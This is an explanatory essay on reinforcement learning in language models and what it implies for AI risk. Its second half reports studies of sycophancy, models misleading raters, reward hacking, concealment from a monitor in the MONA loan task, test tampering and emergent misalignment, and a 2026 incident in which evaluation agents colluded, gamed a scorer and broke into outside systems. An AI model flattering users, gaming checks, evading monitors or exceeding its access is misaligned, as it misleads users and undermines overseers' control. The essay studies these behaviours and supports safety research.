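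Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, but he gave no date. In September 2026 Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten, still described the current recipe as a transformer (the usual network design for language models) plus RL, in a discussion Patel published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Sutton has meanwhile co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence.

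### One bit for a long attempt

The best-developed argument that RL is weak counts information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass/fail reward therefore carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. If the model passes with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In pretraining, the model learns the actual next token, which carries −log₂ p bits if the model had given it probability p. In a late 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared this with the information from reinforcement learning for a one-token answer. Some values from his formulas are below.

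| Chance of the right answer | Average information from pass or fail | Information from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.001% | 0.0002 bits | 16.6 bits |

An untrained model completing "The sky is" learns a lot from being shown "blue" but almost nothing from being told that "halcyon" is wrong. Patel thinks this explains why RL needs a strong starting model, and why it seems only to bring out what that model could already do. It also explains why developers prefer problems that the model solves 20% to 80% of the time, where each pass/fail result gives at least 0.72 bits of information on average.

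The information per token falls further as tasks get longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord estimates that pretraining supplies about 3 bits per token for most of its length, while a 10,000-token attempt with a pass/fail reward supplies less than 0.0001. He guesses that an attempt at a task at the edge of what OpenAI's o3 model could do takes about a million tokens, which brings the rate below a millionth of a bit per token.

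The pass/fail verdicts on R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, while its 14.8 trillion pretraining tokens carried about 44 trillion bits at Ord's rate. Yet its accuracy on the AIME rose about fivefold during RL, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a test score will rise.

Ord himself gives several reasons for caution. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may learn much less than that in pretraining. Designers can give partial credit, which carries more information than a pass or fail. Some bits are also more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded nearly always helps, while knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment seldom does.

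He reconciled the argument with RL's success by suggesting that RL teaches a narrow set of skills in depth, whereas pretraining taught thousands of skills that nobody had aimed at. He therefore predicted that new models would show fewer unexpected abilities, and said that progress on targeted tests would mean less than it once did.

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, at first agreed with this reasoning. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he argues that RL's few bits are valuable because all of them concern success at the task. By bit count, training a model to imitate its own successful attempts should easily beat RL, because the model learns from every token, but he says that it usually does worse. He infers that most of what the model learns by imitation is incidental wording, which drowns out whatever made the attempts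 succeed.

Millidge calls the post speculative and reports no experiments of his own. He still holds part of the argument he once accepted. He thinks RL can move a model's parameters only a short distance, though very precisely, so developers first have to bring the model close to the target with "mid-training", further pretraining on text that resembles the tasks. Cursor's experiment with extra pretraining on code fits this view.

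The limit of one bit per attempt also applies strictly only when the model gets no outside response before the score. A coding agent reads files and error messages during its attempt, and each later update depends on what it read, so some of that information can affect what it learns even though the mask keeps it from being trained to predict that text. Patel thinks people learn far more from such information. He writes that a repeat entrepreneur learns very little from whether her last company succeeded or failed, compared with what she saw along the way.

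### What more RL would cost

In November 2025, Ord examined how much computation RL needs to improve a model. OpenAI had published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME. In one, 100 times as much RL computation raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%. In the other, letting the trained model use 100 times as much computation when answering raised it from about 20% to 80%. Because the gain from RL was about half as large, Ord estimated that going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL. A chart for o3 roughly matched this estimate, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL computation. By the same reasoning, matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much RL.

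Early increases in RL added little to the total cost of training because RL started small. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 1. Raising RL tenfold takes the total from 101 to 110, and a second tenfold increase takes it to 200. A third takes it to 1,100, or 5.5 times as much. Ord therefore forecast perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning after GPT-5 before the cheap gains from RL ran out. After that, he expected most improvement to come from letting models think for longer, which adds to the cost of every use.

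The research group Epoch AI disputed the strength of this evidence in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It noted that Ord read the slopes from a few points, and that outsiders can't see details that such trends often depend on. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one published comparison, a recipe called ScaleRL improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. If that held at the scale of o1, Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to about 100-fold, but the comparison used far less computation than o1 did.

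Epoch AI agrees with Ord that RL's gains come largely through longer outputs, but disagrees that the cost will stay high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

### Tasks that can be repeated cheaply

Computer use, where a model operates ordinary websites and applications, is an exception to Karpathy's rule. Checking whether an order went through is easy, yet progress has been slow. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from mid-2026, Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A thousand agents can each repair an identical copy of a program, but they can't all practise buying things on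 Amazon, because the company would detect and block them. He acknowledges that models were also trained on a smaller amount of good visual data, and that video fills up their context quickly.

Developers can build copies of popular websites, and Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI systems can build these copies well. Starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election is harder to copy. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one decision changed to see whether that decision mattered. RL on language models needs so many attempts that Patel sees no direct way to train for such work.

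The laboratories hope that practice in thousands of repeatable environments will generalize, producing a model that can handle a new situation by learning within a single session. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether this will work. As evidence against it, he cites a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that a model trained on short contexts may get worse when people use it on long ones, though Patel concedes that he may be reading too much into the remark.

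Researchers who train these models were somewhat more hopeful in the September 2026 discussion. Millidge said RL already generalizes in practice. But when Patel asked what could still prevent radical change by 2036, he described models that excel at whatever developers put into a test or training environment and do less well outside it. John Schulman, who led the design of PPO, described a cycle in which a new model amazes people and then starts to feel dumb after a month or so.

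### Measured progress and its causes

Scores have risen fast since Ord's forecasts. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring beyond 16 hours. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

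AI performance in mathematics improved even faster. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%, on an earlier version of the problem set.

These results don't refute Ord. He had allowed for another jump or two, and OpenAI and its rivals publish too little about the computation they use for RL to show how much each gain required. Both tests also consist of tasks with checkable results, where Karpathy, Ord and Patel all expected RL to work best, so the tests give little information about Ord's other forecast, that gains would be narrower.

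RL alone doesn't account for the rise, because part of it comes from longer reasoning. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably developed from 3.6. RL made only a small difference when the length of the reasoning was held fixed, and most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. RL still deserves some of the credit for that gain, because it taught the model to make good use of the extra length.

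Pretraining has improved as well. Lambert cites a finding from Xiaomi's MiMo models that the share of mathematics and code in pretraining limits the performance a model can reach through RL. Epoch AI notes that models are rapidly improving at problems they must solve without writing out any reasoning, a trend that RL does not appear to drive.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives most of the credit to more and better data. He describes RL as a way of producing such data: developers use computation to find correct attempts, then train the model to predict them. As evidence, he cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but can't copy its training tricks that way. But the small gap doesn't separate the effect of data from that of RL, because the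 answers of a model trained with RL contain what RL taught it. If RL were only a way of finding good examples, imitating those examples should work equally well, and Millidge says it usually works worse.

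## What the distinction implies for risk

Much of the older writing on AI risk described an agent that learns by RL and comes to pursue reward, or some other goal, against its developers' wishes. Whether that description fits a chatbot depends partly on how much RL its training contains. If the conditioning hypothesis is right and preference fine-tuning only adjusts a predictor of text, it may be safer than full RL.

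### Turner's case for light RLHF

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on RL theory, defends a version of this view in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024). ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.) He finds it implausible that developers could scale up pretraining, add light RLHF and end up with a schemer, a model that feigns cooperation while pursuing its own aims.

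In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that RL typically creates a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and that a more intelligent system would tend to take control of that signal instead of doing its task. Turner replies that in modern methods reward only controls the strength of each parameter update. The language model never received the scores of its two moon answers, so it doesn't follow that training made it seek a high score.

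In an earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. That essay covers only policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. Commenters on the 2024 essay objected that a program like AlphaGo also searches ahead through possible moves, directly looking for whatever wins, but Turner disagreed even in that case.

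Turner also attacks the "counting argument" for scheming. Its proponents reason that a model with almost any hidden goal could behave well in training as a means to that goal, whereas an honest model needs fairly specific goals. They conclude that there are more possible schemers than honest models, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner answers that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. One network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though a vast number of functions fit those 992 and fail on nearly all the rest. His critics replied that proponents of the counting argument had never meant to count functions. Turner thinks the alternative, counting the parameter settings that lead to scheming, requires an understanding of networks that nobody has.

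Turner's conclusion excludes models that developers purposely train to be autonomous agents, and he doesn't claim that alignment is easy. A commenter asked about training models for a very long time in rich environments that reward outcomes, until they pursue specific outcomes in a wide variety of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea ("You train for agency, you might well get agency"), but he did not think it obvious that disaster would follow by default.

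Several commenters accepted the narrow claim but thought it covered little. One thought the probability that light RLHF produces a schemer was closer to 5% than 0.1%, and suspected that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 had already had a good deal of RL on outcomes such as working code. A more hostile commenter replied that Bostrom was describing a system that keeps learning in use and maximizes long-term consequences, so evidence about RLHF has little bearing on his argument. This commenter added that RL algorithms are designed with reward maximization in mind, and that although deep learning may not achieve it, this is no reason to expect the result to be safe.

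In an exchange about whether RLHF only reweights what a pretrained model can already do, a commenter defined light RLHF as RLHF that steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new. Under that definition, developers could train a second copy of the pretrained model to monitor the tuned one, and the monitor would be as competent as the model it watched. Someone else doubted this because deceiving can be easier than detecting deception. The proposal is also weaker where RL does expand a model's abilities, as it did for writing program specifications.

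Turner gives good reasons not to conclude that a model is a reward-seeking agent just because its training is called "reinforcement learning". But in 2024 he set aside training with long rollouts and rewards for outcomes, which developers of coding agents were using by 2026.

### Raters as judges and as targets

RLHF isn't necessarily safe just because people supply the judgements. A version of AlphaZero that learned only by playing against hired humans would be influenced by them, but it wouldn't imitate them or do what they want. It would learn to exploit the weaknesses in their play.

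An RLHF rater compares two answers and approves the one closer to what the developers want. This is much easier than the job of a Go player hired to teach a program to play cautiously, who would have to wait for a cautious move and then start losing on purpose. Losing on purpose would achieve nothing if the program was already certain to win, and it would be a clumsy way to teach a style that shows only over many moves.

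The contrast holds as long as raters can tell what they are approving. When they can't, an answer can also earn approval by exploiting their weaknesses. The best-documented result is sycophancy, in which a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.

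"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether people's preferences encourage sycophancy. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's comparison data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these features predicted which answer people had preferred 71.3% of the time. Agreement with the user was consistently one of the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

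Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the persuasive answer below a correction that also explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the team had picked each persuasive answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

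Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was present before Claude 2's RL stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to it. Two measured forms increased during RL, but two forms decreased when the team used best-of-n sampling with the same reward model and a different starting model. A reward model that mildly favours flattery can still reduce it in a model that flatters even more. The experiments show that the reward model did not reliably penalize sycophancy, but not that RL created it.

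Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how RLHF affects the raters. They ran ordinary PPO on two 7-billion-parameter models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' output from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

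| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

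Actual correctness barely changed. On the reading task, the tuned models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, the tuned model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the tuned model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untuned model's passed 58.3%, yet only the tuned model's program passed all the student's own tests. The students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't careless.

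In a further run, Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, and the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often. The same RL algorithm, on the same one-step task, had different effects with a better reward. The programming result also complicates any contrast between human taste and checkable rewards. The reward there was a weak check, which the team chose because students tended to write only two or three simple tests.

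The results of both studies can be explained without assuming that the model has a goal. A predictor conditioned on "this answer convinces a hurried reader" would write the same things. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity and had identified a deliberately backdoored model almost perfectly. On their own model, it did little better than guessing. Perhaps the tuned model doesn't represent its wrong answers as deceptions, or perhaps the detector was looking for the wrong signal. Whether the model intends to deceive hardly matters to someone who relies on its answers.

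Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and Wen and colleagues' raters worked under tight time limits. But researchers have continued to find the problem. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), which traces sycophancy to preference data, cites later work in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic, and conversational context often increased sycophancy.

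### Approval one step at a time

A policy can exploit its reward in a single step by giving a flattering answer. With more steps, it can also use an early action to make a later one look better, which is harder for an overseer to notice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper. At least two steps must be necessary to the hack, and a step ends when the environment responds or a reward arrives.

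Ordinary RL gives an early action credit for everything that follows. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives it credit for two things only:

credit for action a in state s = immediate reward + overseer's approval of a

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. In the two-room example, a learner that counts only immediate reward takes the 1 point in the front room. If an overseer who knows about the left button adds 5 points for going through the door, the same learner goes through and reaches the 10 points. It does so because the overseer understood the plan, not because the learner found the larger reward by trial and error.

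Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) uses one-step optimization, the basis for the objection that preference fine-tuning is not full reinforcement learning, as a safety measure. The model still acts over many steps, and its actions change its situation, but training treats each step much like a contextual bandit problem, so an early action gets no credit for making later cheating possible. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three small environments, each designed so that a policy could gain reward by cheating, and gave both methods the same rewards and approvals.

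In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second language model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary RL, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all expected the same output, and then programs that passed them. Its reward rose while its programs did badly on hidden tests. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on the hidden tests. Both models tried this strategy during training, but only ordinary RL reinforced it.

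The loan environment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary RL almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then based its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary RL model's decisions got much worse and the MONA model's did not.

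In one run, a programming mistake rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still didn't. The researchers think it was already reluctant to do so before their training began. If so, some of the concealment came from the starting model's habits, and RL built on them.

The third environment was a simple grid with no language model. An agent got 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. An honest route of 10 steps would earn 0.90, while an agent that used one block to obstruct the camera and then pushed both into the hole might take 30 steps and earn 1.70. Farquhar and colleagues varied the training horizon, the number of steps ahead that training took into account. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in a single block. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely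 to obstruct the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, although a safe setting still existed.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. When the team let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the outcome as the approval, the policy learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. Approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer in advance. Silver and Sutton object to this prejudgement. Farquhar and colleagues want to keep the agent to plans its overseer understands, and they accept that this limits what it can learn. They say that AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts, would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

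*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* doesn't recommend its method for current systems and advises better monitoring first. MONA does nothing about sycophancy or programs that hard-code the expected test results, because both take one step. It removes only the incentive to cheat over several steps, so a model could still cheat this way for other reasons. The evidence comes from two-step tasks and a toy grid, all designed so that cheating would get more reward. It is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often long training leads to multi-step cheating in practice or how much ability a developer would give up to prevent it.

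### When a check can be cheated

Checkable rewards remove the rater, but a policy can still cheat the check. KwaiKAT found coding agents that had tampered with tests. Models also cheat in evaluations, and METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes using their written reasoning to detect it. METR concluded that the models knew the cheating was not what users intended and did it anyway. This finding is stronger than Wen and colleagues' result, which did not indicate whether the model distinguished a convincing answer from a correct one.

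Another worry is that cheating spreads to other behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model ways of cheating through specially written documents or prompts, then trained it on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also misbehaved on tests unrelated to earning reward. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code, including code for the experiment itself.

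The researchers next applied ordinary RLHF with chat-style prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Preference fine-tuning on single answers had not corrected its behaviour over many turns, which is a practical reason not to judge a coding agent by how it behaves in conversation. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating.

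The most informative remedy was to tell the model, in its training prompts, that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This is hard to explain if the model simply learned to want reward, because the rewarded actions were the same. It is easier to explain if the model is still partly a predictor of text. In human writing, someone who breaks the rules to win often does other bad things too, while someone who cheats with permission does not. If so, the conditioning hypothesis is less reassuring than its supporters might hope, because training can condition a predictor to do what a cheat would do.

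The experiment shows that cheating can spread, but it doesn't measure how often it does, because Anthropic gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose environments where the tricks would work.

### The 2026 incident and the training pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a company blog post about the report, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

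The investigators' conclusion about motive connects the incident to the dispute over reward. OpenAI had said that the agents were after the test solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, says that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept it.

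The agents put their effort into the score instead of the task, which resembles the behaviour in Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But the definition requires an agent to do this reliably, which one incident can't establish. The agents were also in an evaluation, where the score was a test result and not a training reward. A model might pursue a high score there because RL had rewarded similar conduct, or because it thought the task required one.

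Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. On 4 August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In all of these tests, the models were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards.

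Both companies then paused some training. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported OpenAI's announcement on 18 August. OpenAI said in a post on its new safeguards that a significant number of workloads involving its Astra models would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It had resumed most of its RL by then, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

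The pauses are weak evidence that RL caused the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. A company would want both safeguards whatever had caused the behaviour, because before release a model acts most freely in RL environments.

In its later alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic points more directly to training. It says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that give models an incentive to misbehave, and that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, interprets the pause as an admission that the training data was teaching models to act this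 way. That goes further than Anthropic, which calls the matter "unsettled science".

Several explanations fit the incidents equally well. The agents had to be able to act over many turns, since a chatbot that writes one answer and stops can't spend days attacking a scorer. But a developer can give tools and a long task to a model that has had no multi-turn training, so we can't tell from this ability which training produced the behaviour. Pretraining supplied much of the models' knowledge of computer security, and the instructions, the missing safeguards and the messages between agents may all have contributed. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so an agent's stated reasons may not be its own.

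METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, including how training and deployment conditions gave rise to the agents' motives. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so they could run the same sealed evaluation on copies from before and after each stage. If the interest in the scorer first appeared after RL on checkable rewards, that would be much better evidence about its cause than any reconstruction of what the July agents wrote to one another.
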